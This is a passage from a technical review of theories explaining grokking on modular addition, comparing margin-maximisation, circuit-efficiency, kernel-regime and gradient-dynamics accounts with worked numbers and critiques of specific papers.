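The cause is the same preference for few inputs that helped with the majority vote. A random direction spreads its weight over all the coordinates, so no small group of them carries much information about the label. In 100,000 dimensions, for instance, the 12.5 units would shift a typical coordinate by only about 0.04, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that relies on few coordinates can still separate 32 training points by exploiting chance patterns in the noise, but these do not recur in the test set.

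The margin theory describes both experiments equally well. In both, the normalised margin rises after the kernel regime because the weights shrink while the network continues to fit its data, but test accuracy rises to 100% in one and falls to chance in the other. A margin is measured relative to a particular norm on a particular set of parameters, which together determine which classifiers count as simple. A large margin improves generalisation when the true rule is simple in that sense. If the rule is instead simple in the sense that applies in the kernel regime, switching to the large-margin solution makes generalisation worse.

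The timing formula contains only α and λ, so it is the same for both. It predicts when the solution changes but not whether the change is an improvement. Explaining grokking on modular addition therefore also requires evidence that a large margin suits that task.

### Circuits that produce larger logits for their norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer evidence of that kind without analysing the path of training. They define a circuit as a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. On their account, grokking requires that the network can learn both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and that the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and weight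 decay then shifts norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one because the latter is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough in a small simulation. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits, and gradient descent learned only their strengths. The test loss fell late when all three ingredients were present, never fell when the generalising table was made less efficient, and fell immediately when both tables learned at the same speed.

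They also proved how weight decay divides strength between circuits that give identical logits on the training data. Suppose each circuit is homogeneous of degree κ. Under ordinary weight decay, only the most efficient circuits keep any strength at the minimum of the penalised loss if κ is at least 2, but every circuit keeps some if κ is below 2. In the simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorising table needed twice the norm of the generalising table, so by the theorem the generalising table is eight times as strong. The quadratic network has κ = 3, so in this model the less efficient circuit would disappear.

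The predictions come from asking how efficiency depends on the size of the training set. Each new example gives a memorising circuit something more to store, while a generalising circuit already handles it. Memorisation should therefore win on very small training sets and generalisation on large ones, with a critical size in between. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers trained with AdamW on addition modulo 113:

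| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation becomes less efficient with more data, and generalisation does not | Compare norms and logits in networks trained on random labels and in networks whose logits are almost entirely waves | Memorising networks needed a larger norm for the same logit as the data grew; wave-based networks did not |
| A network that has generalised will lose its accuracy on a small enough training set ("ungrokking") | Train on the full table, then continue on a subset | Test accuracy fell sharply below a certain subset size |
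| The strength of weight decay does not affect that size | Repeat with different weight decay | The curves almost coincided |
| Near the critical size, a network may generalise late and only partly ("semi-grokking") | 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs | At least 6 runs clearly did so |

The second and third results are the most persuasive, because they were surprising and because ungrokking also appeared on nine other tasks, and in most of them weight decay again did not affect the critical size. The fourth, semi-grokking, is weaker support, because it occurred in few runs and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not strictly imply it. The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had first learned the full table settled at that level with only 800 to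 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds, and therefore the critical size.

In both ungrokking and misgrokking, continued training destroys a good solution. Misgrokking happens on unchanged data when the network leaves the kernel regime, whereas ungrokking happens after the experimenter removes enough data that memorising the rest requires a smaller parameter norm than the general rule does.

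### How efficiency differs from a margin theorem

Efficiency is closely related to the normalised margin. If two circuits produce the same logits on the training set, their margins are equal, and the one with the smaller norm has the larger normalised margin. But Varma and colleagues measured only the size of the correct logit, whereas the margin also depends on the wrong ones. When discussing their measure of circuit strength, they acknowledge that a large correct logit does not lower the loss if the wrong logits are just as large.

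Morwani and colleagues derived the waves from the margin problem on the complete table, whereas Varma and colleagues take the circuits as given and prove only how weight decay would divide strength between them. Varma and colleagues measured, but did not prove, that the generalising circuit is more efficient, and their results varied considerably between random seeds. Their measurements include incomplete training sets, which the theorem of Morwani and colleagues does not cover.

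Varma and colleagues are less specific about timing. They assume that the generalising circuit is slow to learn, leave the reason as an open question, and give no formula for the delay. They accept that large starting weights can slow learning on tasks such as image classification, but expect another cause in modular arithmetic, where grokking occurs with starting weights of ordinary size. If they are right, the time (1/λ) log α describes a delay that researchers can induce with large starting weights, and the delay that Power and colleagues first observed may have a different cause.

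Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since grokking also occurs without it. They suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias, including its bias towards large margins, adds to the effect of weight decay, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two. This would explain why weaker weight decay lengthens the delay but does not make it infinite. They offer this idea as speculation and did not test it.

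## Why early memorisation fails and a large margin generalises on modular addition

The theorems about the late switch do not establish that the kernel predictor generalises badly on modular addition and the large-margin solution generalises well. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to prove both claims, and they changed their explanation between its first and second versions.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues reported in a 2023 workshop abstract, *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, that quadratic networks with the largest margin, normalised by the largest absolute weight, generalise from about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs. In their experiments, gradient descent tended to maximise the margin without any penalty on the weights. They suggested that grokking might occur because the network first overfits in the kernel regime, then leaves it and maximises the margin.

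In the full 2024 paper, Mohamadi and colleagues add a small explicit penalty on the largest absolute weight, where they had previously relied on gradient descent alone to find a large margin. The penalty imitates the norm that AdamW bounds. They also add a regression version of the task, whose theorem requires small weights and involves no margin. They conclude that grokking comes from the transition out of the kernel regime. The 2023 title gave margin maximisation as the explanation, but they now treat it as one form that the later stage of training can take.

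### Every relabelling is equally hard

To a network with one-hot inputs, a residue is only a position in a list. Suppose someone shuffles the names of the residues, using one shuffle for a, another for b and a third for the answer c. The rule then becomes

σ₁(a) + σ₂(b) = σ₃(c) (mod p)

where each σ is a shuffle. The new table usually looks nothing like addition, and for p = 5 there are already 17,280 different ones. Shuffling a network's weights in the same way turns a network that fits one table into a network that fits another. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, the shuffled weights are as likely as the original ones, and every gradient step preserves the correspondence. Training therefore has the same expected error on addition as on any relabelled table. Mohamadi and colleagues prove this for gradient descent, extend it to Adam, and expect it to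 cover transformers with small modifications.

The symmetry alone cannot explain the early failure, because it holds throughout training, including when networks generalise. In the kernel regime, however, the output is a weighted sum of functions that depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. Weighted sums of the same few functions must therefore fit all the relabelled tables.

To see how many functions this takes, write each table as a list of p³ numbers, one for every triple (a, b, c), with a 1 where c is the right answer and a 0 elsewhere. Such a list contains p² ones, so a predictor that always outputs zero has a total squared error of p². The lower bound then follows in three steps:

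1. All the tables share an average value of 1/p. Predicting this constant removes only a fraction 1/p of the error.
2. Averaging a table over any one of a, b and c also gives 1/p everywhere. What remains after subtracting the constant therefore depends on all three variables together, and no function of one or two of them helps.
3. Over all relabellings, this remainder spreads evenly over (p − 1)³ perpendicular directions. A set of N fixed functions covers at most N directions, so on average it captures at most a fraction N/(p − 1)³ of the remainder.

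A training pair in the classification task provides p functions, one for each possible answer. With n training pairs, the expected squared error of a kernel predictor, as a fraction of the error from always outputting zero, is at least

1 − 1/p − (n/p²) · exp(2/(p − 1))

For p = 97 this gives:

| Training pairs | Share of the table | Kernel error, relative to always outputting zero |
|---|---|---|
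| 941 | 10% | at least 89% |
| 2,050 | 22% | at least 77% |
| 3,764 | 40% | at least 58% |
| 4,510 | 48% | at least 50% |
| 7,527 | 80% | at least 17% |

The bound is close to the fraction of the table outside the training set. In squared error, a kernel predictor can therefore do little better than a lookup table that stores the training pairs and outputs zero for everything else. The same argument applies to longer sums, where a kernel predictor also needs a constant fraction of all possible examples.

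A network can, however, have a large squared error and still classify every input correctly. For example, a network that gives every right answer a logit of 0.1 and every wrong answer 0 classifies the whole table correctly, yet its squared error is 81% of that of an all-zero network. Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy, but they do not prove it. The difference between squared error and accuracy matters most for networks trained with cross-entropy, since that loss does not push the logits towards 0 and 1. For those networks, the evidence of poor early accuracy is experimental, such as the run by Lyu and colleagues in which accuracy stayed near 1% when the network was trained on 40% of the table.

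### The same kernel can fit the training set

Grokking also requires the early network to fit its training data, and Mohamadi and colleagues show that fixed features can be enough for this. Their theorem concerns the regression version, in which the network receives a triple (a, b, c) and should output p if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise. If the first-layer weights start as uniform random numbers, the kernel predictor can fit any labels on n distinct triples, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the width exceeds

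36 ρ log(n/δ)

Here ρ is the number of training triples that contain the most common value of c. For a large random training set, ρ is close to n/p. The proof works because the random squares (u_a + v_b)² differ from pair to pair. With enough neurons, no triple's features are a linear combination of the other triples' features, so for any list of labels, some setting of the weights produces it.

The guarantee requires far more neurons than the experiments use. In their regression runs, Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks of width 4p on 2p^2.25 triples. At p = 97 that would be 388 neurons and about 59,000 triples, for which the theorem requires roughly 300,000 neurons. They also prove that the kernel cannot fit every possible labelling with fewer than n/(3p) neurons, about 200 here. The experimental networks fall between these two widths, where neither result applies, so the theory makes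 memorisation in the kernel regime plausible for them but does not prove it.

### Small weights and about p² triples

Once a network leaves the kernel regime, its features depend on the labels, and the lower bound no longer applies. Fitting the training data still guarantees nothing about other data unless something restricts the set of networks that could have fitted it. In the regression theorem, the restriction is a limit r on the largest absolute weight.

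Rademacher complexity measures the size of such a restricted set by testing it on noise. Attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training example, and look for the network in the set whose outputs correlate best with the signs. If even the best correlation is weak, the set is too small to fit noise, and a network from it that fits the real labels has probably found a real pattern. For quadratic networks of width h, Mohamadi and colleagues bound the average best correlation by

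324 h r³ √(p/n)

When the training loss is exactly zero, an existing theorem for squared loss bounds the test loss by roughly the square of this quantity, which is h² r⁶ p/n if we ignore constants and logarithms.

Small weights are enough to fit the data: a wave network of width 8p, built much like the maximum-margin network for the complete table, fits every triple with no weight above 1. Setting h = 8p and r = 1 gives a test loss of order p³/n. Always outputting zero gives a loss of p, so the loss relative to this baseline is of order p²/n. Therefore, any network that fits the training set and whose largest weight is nearly as small as possible generalises once n is well above p².

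For p = 97, p² is 9,409 of the 912,673 triples, or about 1%, and only about 97 of those would contain a right answer. A kernel predictor trained on that many triples still has at least 98% of the error of a predictor that always outputs zero. This is the clearest contrast in the paper because both results concern squared loss. The upper bound also extends to accuracy, since the fraction of misclassified pairs is at most twice the relative loss.

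### A large margin and about p^(5/3) pairs

For classification, the theorem normalises the margin by the largest absolute weight. If no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, the wave network of width 8p has a margin of 4p, which is 388 at p = 97. Under the same limit, the memorising network described earlier has a margin of only 4, although it uses 2p² neurons. Filling that width with copies of the wave network's neurons would give a margin of about p², which at p = 97 is roughly 2,350 times the memorising network's margin.

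Mohamadi and colleagues prove that any quadratic network whose width is at least 8p and proportional to p, and whose normalised margin on the training set is at least a constant times p, has a test error of at most about

√(p^(5/3)/n)

up to constants and logarithms. The method is called PAC-Bayes, and it measures how much noise a network's weights can absorb. If predictions survive heavy noise, the exact weights do not matter, and the training data had to determine only a rough version of them. That leaves less room for overfitting. The exponent 5/3 comes out as follows:

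1. Scale the network so that its largest weight is 1, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. When σ is above 1, each logit changes by at most about √h σ³, because the random changes in different neurons partly cancel.
2. The predictions survive if this change stays below a quarter of the margin. With both the margin and the width h proportional to p, the noise can be as large as σ ≈ p^(1/6).
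3. The information that the training data must supply is at most about the number of weights divided by σ². This is p²/p^(1/3) = p^(5/3), and the test error is at most about the square root of this amount divided by n.

The tolerable noise is larger than the weights themselves. A large margin at this scale requires thousands of small contributions that add up in the same direction, while the noise in them averages out. (One step of the printed proof adds a second set of neurons that would cancel the network's whole output. Giving the added neurons zero input weights repairs it.)

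At p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 of the 9,409 pairs, or 22%. This share equals p^(−1/3), so it halves when p grows eightfold. These figures show how the requirement scales, not that 2,050 pairs are guaranteed to be enough. Even without its constants, the bound on the error falls below 10% only when n is more than 100 times p^(5/3), which exceeds the whole table unless p is above a million. With the constants in the proof, the bound at p = 97 is above 1 for any training set that fits in the table.

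This proof uses waves only to show that a large margin is possible, so the theorem doesn't determine which features other large-margin networks use. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues does determine the features, but only for training on the complete addition table, which leaves no sums to predict. The two theorems also use different norms, so neither implies the other.

### No theorem shows that training reaches this margin

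The bound is useful only if training reaches a margin within a constant factor of the maximum, and no result guarantees that it does. The theorem of Wei and colleagues covers only the global minimum, and the result for AdamW gives only a KKT point.

Mohamadi and colleagues combine their bound with Lyu and Li's theorem and conclude that, with enough data, gradient descent "will eventually find a generalizing solution". The two results don't fully support that conclusion. Lyu and Li's theorem also guarantees convergence only to a KKT point, and it concerns the Euclidean norm, whereas the bound concerns the largest weight. These norms can favour different networks, because a limit on the largest weight favours using every available neuron. At p = 71, the seven-frequency network that did best under the Euclidean norm has a margin of about 21 when no weight exceeds 1, while the wave network of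 width 8p has a margin of 284.

The same problem may have appeared in the 2024 experiments. In the regression runs with a penalty of 10⁻⁴, the largest weight stayed roughly constant as p grew, as the theorem requires. Without the penalty, a few weights grew with p. Mohamadi and colleagues believe this is unimportant for training as a whole, but it matters for the theorem, because doubling the largest weight can cut the normalised margin by a factor of eight if the raw margin stays the same.

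### Kernel change, starting scale and sample size

To test whether networks memorise before they learn features, Mohamadi and colleagues compared the kernel during training with the kernel at the start. The quadratic network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. A one-layer transformer behaved the same way. The small change before fitting is good evidence that the networks were in the kernel regime. The large change afterwards is harder to interpret, because the comparison does not correct for the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a degree-3 network multiplies its kernel by 16 without changing the direction of any feature.

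Reducing the scale of the starting weights narrowed and eventually closed the gap between the training and test curves, both in classification and in regression at p = 47. This agrees with the theory, since a network that starts with very small weights has to leave the kernel regime before it can fit anything. But both curves rose more slowly, and final generalisation came later than with ordinary starting weights.

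The evidence on sample size comes from networks trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs at several values of p. At p = 97, this is 4,096 pairs, or 44% of the table. These networks generalised after a delay, which supports p^(5/3) as a sufficient amount of data. This is an upper bound on the data needed, and doesn't show whether far fewer pairs would be enough.

The classification runs also provide little evidence about timing. The penalty was only 10⁻²⁰, so it was negligible until the loss gradient had shrunk to about that size. To speed up training, Mohamadi and colleagues divided each gradient by its length, which keeps the steps equally long however small the loss becomes. Plain gradient descent takes smaller and smaller steps as the loss shrinks, so the delays in these runs cannot test a formula such as (1/λ) log α.

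### Sine activations and another route to generalisation

Generalisation can also be bounded using the number of neurons instead of the margin. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) begins with a bound of this kind. It studies sums of m numbers modulo p in a two-layer network that adds the numbers' one-hot vectors before the first layer, so their order makes no difference. For many activation functions, including ReLU, powers and sine, it proves that any network of width d generalises if it fits about dp training examples, up to logarithmic factors.

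For a quadratic network of width 8p, this count is 8p², more than the p² entries in the whole table for two numbers, so wide networks need a finer measure, such as the margin. A sine network, however, can solve the task with two neurons. In the first, the weight on residue r is 2πr/p, so the neuron's input is 2π/p times the sum, and its sine does not change when the sum grows by p. In the second, each weight is larger by π/(2m). Since every input contains exactly m numbers, this shifts the angle by a quarter turn and gives the cosine.

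About p examples are therefore enough for a sine network of constant width, or 97 at p = 97, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and Li also prove that every method that treats the answer labels alike, such as Adam and gradient descent with random output weights, needs at least a constant times p examples. Intuitively, these methods cannot distinguish between answers that never occurred in training. A narrow sine network cannot memorise a large enough training set without generalising, whatever its margin, so a large margin is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation on this task.

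For wide networks, Huang and Li use margins to obtain bounds that do not depend on the width. For sine networks with at least 2p neurons, they divide the margin by the largest total of absolute output weights feeding any one answer. If the result is at least a constant, the test error is at most about p/√n. This bound is informative when adding three or more numbers. For two numbers, it needs more than p² random draws to be informative, and that many draws already cover most of the addition table, so the p^(5/3) bound for quadratic networks is stronger.

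The bound for ReLU networks normalises by the norms of both layers and is far weaker. The table shows how it compares at p = 97, ignoring logarithms and unstated constants.

| Numbers in the sum | Possible inputs, in order | ReLU error bound divided by sine error bound | ReLU width required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,409 | 2,600 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 912,673 | 970,000 | 30 million |
| 4 | 88.5 million | 420 million | 760 million |

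These ratios do not measure how much worse ReLU networks are, because the proof relies on one ReLU construction with a very small margin. Huang and Li attribute the exponential growth to that construction, and the ReLU networks they trained reached much larger margins at much smaller widths.

In experiments with matched widths, data and AdamW settings, sine networks still needed fewer neurons and fewer examples than ReLU networks to reach a given test accuracy. Replacing ReLU with sine in the feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer trained on sums of three numbers modulo 97 also reduced the data needed. Some of the advantage must come from the activation itself, because a sine neuron has the right period built in, while a ReLU network has to approximate it.

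Huang and Li trained wide networks with Muon and varied the weight decay. They measured the margin at the 0.5th percentile instead of the minimum, which a few outliers often determined. As weight decay rose through a moderate range, normalised margins and test accuracy rose together for both activations. With too much weight decay, the networks no longer fitted their training data and test accuracy fell. Weight decay could also affect accuracy in other ways, so this correlation across final networks does not isolate the effect of the margin. The same pattern appeared for sums of two numbers modulo 307, where the sine bound is too weak to guarantee any generalisation.

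## The view that the path of gradient descent forms the features

A maximum-margin theorem describes the network that training would approach in the best case, but no theorem guarantees that training gets there. The alternative is to follow the weights from their random start and work out which features grow. On this view, each neuron settles on a wave because of the equations that govern its growth, often while its weights are still tiny. The main argument for this approach is that it can answer questions the margin theorem does not, such as which frequency a particular neuron will learn, the order in which frequencies appear and how long they take.

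### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He and colleagues analyse the quadratic network, changed only so that each neuron uses the same vector for both inputs. A random starting vector is a mixture of waves, so at each frequency the neuron has an input wave with size α and phase φ, and an output wave with size β and phase ψ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ is zero when the phases satisfy the condition in the margin theorem.

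While all the weights are very small, the softmax gives every answer a probability close to 1/p. To a good approximation, the neurons then have no effect on one another's gradients, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. For gradient flow on the complete table, each frequency in each neuron follows its own three equations:

rate of change of α = 2p αβ cos D

rate of change of β = p α² cos D

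rate of change of D = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket. The plus sign, which appears in its appendix, is the one that follows from the equations for the two phases.)

Both waves grow if the misalignment D is less than 90° and shrink if it is more. D moves towards zero from either side, and faster when the waves are larger, so alignment and growth reinforce each other. He and colleagues call this a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting size and misalignment. They also describe the frequencies as competing, but at this stage one frequency grows faster than the others without slowing them.

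They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size κ, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability, in a time of order log p/(pκ). For unequal starting sizes they rely on simulations, in which a larger starting size and a smaller misalignment each led to a larger wave after a fixed time.

### A race between two frequencies

Suppose frequencies A and B both start with α = β = κ, but A is misaligned by 30° and B by 90°. Solving the three equations numerically gives the values below. Time is in units of 1/(pκ), and size is β divided by its starting value.

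| Time | Size of A | Misalignment of A | Size of B | Misalignment of B | B as a fraction of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30° | 1 | 90° | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 9.5° | 1.11 | 39° | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.5° | 1.54 | 10° | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 0.3° | 2.06 | 3.7° | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 14.1 | 0.0° | 3.32 | 0.8° | 0.24 |

B cannot grow at first, because cos 90° is zero. By the time B's phases are nearly aligned, A has more than doubled. At time 0.635, A becomes infinite in the equations, while B is only 4.3 times its starting size. Real weights never become infinite, because the equations stop holding once the softmax is no longer nearly uniform. If κ is small enough, though, A is already much larger than B by then.

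A larger starting size can make up for poor alignment. Multiplying both α and β by some factor speeds everything up by the same factor. B reaches infinity at time 0.753, so it would overtake A if it started about 19% larger. A perfectly aligned frequency still takes until time 0.623, so a misalignment of 90° adds only about a fifth to the time. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the sizes of the waves have a standard deviation of about half their mean. Starting size should therefore often matter more than alignment, although the proof covers only alignment.

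The table also shows that the features form early. A is within 2° of perfect alignment when it has little more than doubled, long before a network that started with tiny weights can classify anything. Lyu and Li's theorem about the margin applies only once the network fits all its training data.

All of this depends on small starting weights. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) studied a closely related problem and found that the scale of the starting weights, together with the width and the size of the problem, determines whether gradient flow learns features at all. The equations also assume a quadratic activation and the complete table. He and colleagues acknowledge that quadratic networks often train badly in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons grow so fast that they dominate the output.

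Their experiments mostly use ReLU networks, and they give two reasons to think that the analysis carries over. First, they prove that for a ReLU neuron with a single frequency, each gradient step mainly strengthens that frequency, but also adds some weight at its multiples, by an amount that falls with the square of the multiple. Second, they took a trained ReLU network for p = 23 and changed its activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. The trained weights therefore depend on the even part of the ReLU, which x² can replace.

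### How many neurons combine into a correct network

A neuron with one frequency gives a biased answer, because its output includes terms that depend on its own phase. He et al. show that these terms cancel if every frequency has the same number of neurons, the phases are spread evenly within each frequency, and all neurons are equally strong. They compare the result to a majority vote.

The network also raises the logits of the answers at twice each input. For the pair (3, 8) with p = 23, the right answer 11 gets a logit 2 units above the baseline, the wrong answers 6 and 16 get 1 unit, and all others get 0. These false peaks come from the squared terms. In the maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues, those terms cancel because the two inputs can have different phases. With one shared input vector, the phase of each squared term always matches the output phase, so the term remains.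 The right answer still has the largest logit, and the softmax makes the false peaks negligible once the weights are large enough. But the wrong answers do not all have equal logits, so the margin theorem for separate input vectors does not apply to this network.

The path of gradient descent could also explain why all the frequencies appear. If each neuron settles on a frequency at random, a network with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies has about 47 neurons per frequency, and is very unlikely to miss any. A network with 20 neurons would miss one or two frequencies on average. The margin theorem requires 4(p − 1) neurons, or 88 for p = 23, and at that width random assignment would almost always cover every frequency. Finding all the frequencies in a wide network is therefore weak evidence for either view.

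He and colleagues also measured how much the variety of frequencies matters by building networks with 128 neurons of fixed strength. The cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, even with every frequency present. These comparisons show that the arrangement uses the available weights efficiently, which is close to what a margin theorist would say.

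### Three stages of grokking

The equations assume the complete table, so on their own they cannot describe grokking. He and colleagues instead tracked the frequencies in their grokking run for p = 23, which used a ReLU network. They divide the run into three stages:

| Stage | Steps (approximate) | Weight norm | Frequencies within a neuron | Test performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 2,200 | Rises quickly | All grow at different speeds, and one begins to stand out | Accuracy of about 70%, from mirror images of training pairs |
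| Fast clean-up | 2,200 to 10,000 | Still rises | The strongest grows and the others shrink | Loss falls sharply and accuracy approaches 100% |
| Slow clean-up | After 10,000 | Falls | Weight decay removes the remaining traces | Accuracy creeps up to 100% |

The network memorised the training pairs in two stages. By about step 1,000 it had learned the pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It learned those other pairs only afterwards.

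On this account, the waves are already present when the network memorises the training pairs, but they are mixed with other frequencies that help it fit those pairs and spoil its answers on new ones. In the middle stage, the loss gradient enlarges the main frequency while weight decay removes the rest, so the network does not switch from a memorising circuit to a separate generalising one.

Most of the improvement on the test set came while the weight norm was still rising. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network generalises when weight decay brings its norm down to a suitable level, but it is compatible with a growing normalised margin, which depends on the direction of the weights.

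The evidence comes from watching several quantities change together in one run. The interpretation would be stronger if the researchers had removed the weak frequencies by hand at the end of memorisation and seen test accuracy jump. The account also gives no formula for the length of each stage, so it describes the delay without predicting how long it lasts.

He and colleagues compare their three stages with those in Tian's 2025 framework. In Tian's first stage, learning is lazy (the kernel regime). Features then form independently in the second stage and interact in the third. The match is loose, because in the run for p = 23 the frequencies were already separating during memorisation, whereas purely lazy learning would have left the features fixed.

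### Dormant and active neurons

*Alternating Gradient Flows* predicts the order in which a network learns features. It treats training from very small initial weights as a repeated cycle. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the network's output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction with the highest utility. Utility is the average product of the neuron's output and the part of the target that the network does not yet fit. For a neuron of degree 3 and norm r, the direction changes at a rate proportional to r and the norm at a rate proportional to r², so a tiny neuron can turn a long way while it remains tiny. The first neuron to reach a norm of about 1 becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together to minimise the loss, which changes the remaining error, and the cycle starts again. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with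 a long flat stretch before each drop.

For modular addition, the paper replaces one-hot inputs with a more general code that represents the number a by a fixed list of p numbers, shifted cyclically by a places. The network has to output the same list shifted by a + b places. The waves that make up the list can differ in strength. In the experiment, p was 20 and the list was a sum of three cosine waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5.

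A network with 18 neurons learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. According to the theory, each group of neurons completely removes its own frequency from the error, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. Six neurons are enough for each frequency, which accounts for all 18. A numerical simulation of the cycle, started from the same weights, followed the actual training closely.

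The theory also estimates that, for dormant neurons of a given norm, the wait before a frequency appears is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the wait eight times as long. A maximum-margin theorem gives no such estimate, because it describes a finished network in which all the frequencies are already present.

The paper goes too far in claiming that the strongest frequency is the only local maximum of the utility, so that almost every dormant neuron should turn towards it. If a neuron consists purely of a weaker frequency, adding a small amount ε of the strongest one lowers the utility in proportion to ε² and raises it only in proportion to ε³. The weaker frequency is therefore also a local maximum, and a neuron that starts close to it can stay there. The order of learning can still hold, because neurons aligned with the strongest frequency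 grow fastest and become active first. But the starting weights affect which neuron learns which frequency, as they do in the lottery.

A more serious limitation is that the theory cannot predict the order in which the network learns frequencies in the usual task, because a one-hot vector contains every non-zero frequency with the same strength. Differences in the starting weights must then determine the order. The analysis also assumes squared loss, the complete table and a whole group of neurons that becomes active at once. The proof that the cycle converges to true gradient flow covers only a simpler linear model, and according to the paper, many real loss curves do not look like staircases.

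### From the statistics of the table to waves

The equations for the race describe the weights as waves from the outset. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a later paper, objects that this assumes waves are the right description, and derives the waves from the training data instead.

It starts from the probabilities that link the inputs to the answers. Given only a, every answer is equally likely, so a by itself provides no useful signal. The first useful signal comes from the joint probabilities of b and the answer when a is fixed. In the complete table, these form a p × p matrix that is zero except where the answer equals a + b. Apart from a factor of 1/p, this matrix shifts a list round by a places. All p of these shift matrices have the same eigenvectors (the lists that a shift only multiplies by a constant), which are the complex waves of the Fourier transform.

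For small weights, the leading terms of the gradient contain the data only through these matrices. Writing the weights in terms of the shared eigenvectors splits the equations into separate sets, one for each frequency. With û, v̂ and ŵ for a neuron's Fourier coefficients at one frequency, a bar for the complex conjugate, λ for the weight decay and C for a positive constant, the equation for û is

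rate of change of û ≈ C ŵ v̄̂ − λû

and the other two have the same form. The first term is a product of two coefficients, and it comes from the second-order part of the activation function. This explains a result in the paper's experiments: networks with quadratic or ReLU activations generalised well at a suitable weight decay, while those with linear or tanh activations, which have no second-order part at zero, did not.

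The equations also show how weight decay filters frequencies. As in the earlier two-weight example, a small wave shrinks unless it grows fast enough from the start. The paper proves that a frequency grows large only if its growth time without weight decay is below a limit inversely proportional to λ. In the race between A and B, weight decay eliminates B once λ exceeds 1.33pκ and A once it exceeds 1.57pκ, so only A survives between these values.

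The paper's training runs with p = 113 show a similar threshold for whole networks. The network was trained on 80% of the pairs, a tenth of which had random labels. Without weight decay, it fitted every training label and got none of the test pairs right. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it generalised and still fitted the random labels. With λ = 0.0005, it generalised but no longer fitted them, and with λ = 0.001, it failed to learn. As the norms of the sparse neurons grew, those of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

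A smaller test, with p = 7 and 50 neurons, compared real training with a simulation that started from the same weights but kept only the leading terms of the gradient. About half the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the simulation predicted that frequency correctly for 93% of them. There were only three possible frequencies, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from only about two dozen neurons in a very small network trained on the complete table.

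The same statistics explain why loss at first falls faster on randomly labelled examples than on correct ones. A theorem about the end point of training cannot explain this early effect. Two correct examples with the same a and different b always have different answers, but a random label can match the label of another example that shares an input, and the two examples then reinforce each other.

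The method can also predict features for other tasks before training. For bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, it predicts patterns of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis, and trained networks developed them. Maximising the margin leads to the same prediction, because these patterns are the irreducible representations of the XOR group and XOR meets the conditions of the group theorem of Morwani and colleagues. The result therefore does not favour the path of gradient descent over its end point as the explanation for the features.

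The paper does not claim that its leading terms remain accurate throughout training. In its experiments, the approximate and actual gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Like the lottery account, it explains which features start to grow more convincingly than it explains when test accuracy rises.

### The reply from the margin view

A margin theorist can accept all of this and answer that the end point restricts the possible solutions and the path only selects among them. The best support for this reply comes from the path theories. He et al. point out that when the weights are small, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus a sum over all pairs, where each term is the right answer's logit minus the mean logit. Up to a constant factor, this sum is the average gap that Morwani et al. maximise in their proof. Early training therefore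 increases the same objective, even though the margin itself is still negligible.

The link with dormant neurons is just as close. For one-hot inputs, the highest utility in *Alternating Gradient Flows* is √(2/27)/p^(3/2) for a neuron of norm one. Multiplying this by p/(p − 1) gives exactly the maximum margin of the quadratic network. The best neuron is the same in both theories. The starting weights determine properties such as each neuron's frequency and exact phases, most of which the margin theorem does not fix.

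The reply works better for single neurons than for the network as a whole. If every neuron uses the same frequency, the network achieves the highest average gap, but its smallest margin is tiny. Early training can therefore explain why neurons learn pure waves, but not why the network combines different frequencies. The mixture could come from random starting weights, as in the lottery account, or from later training that raises the smallest margins.

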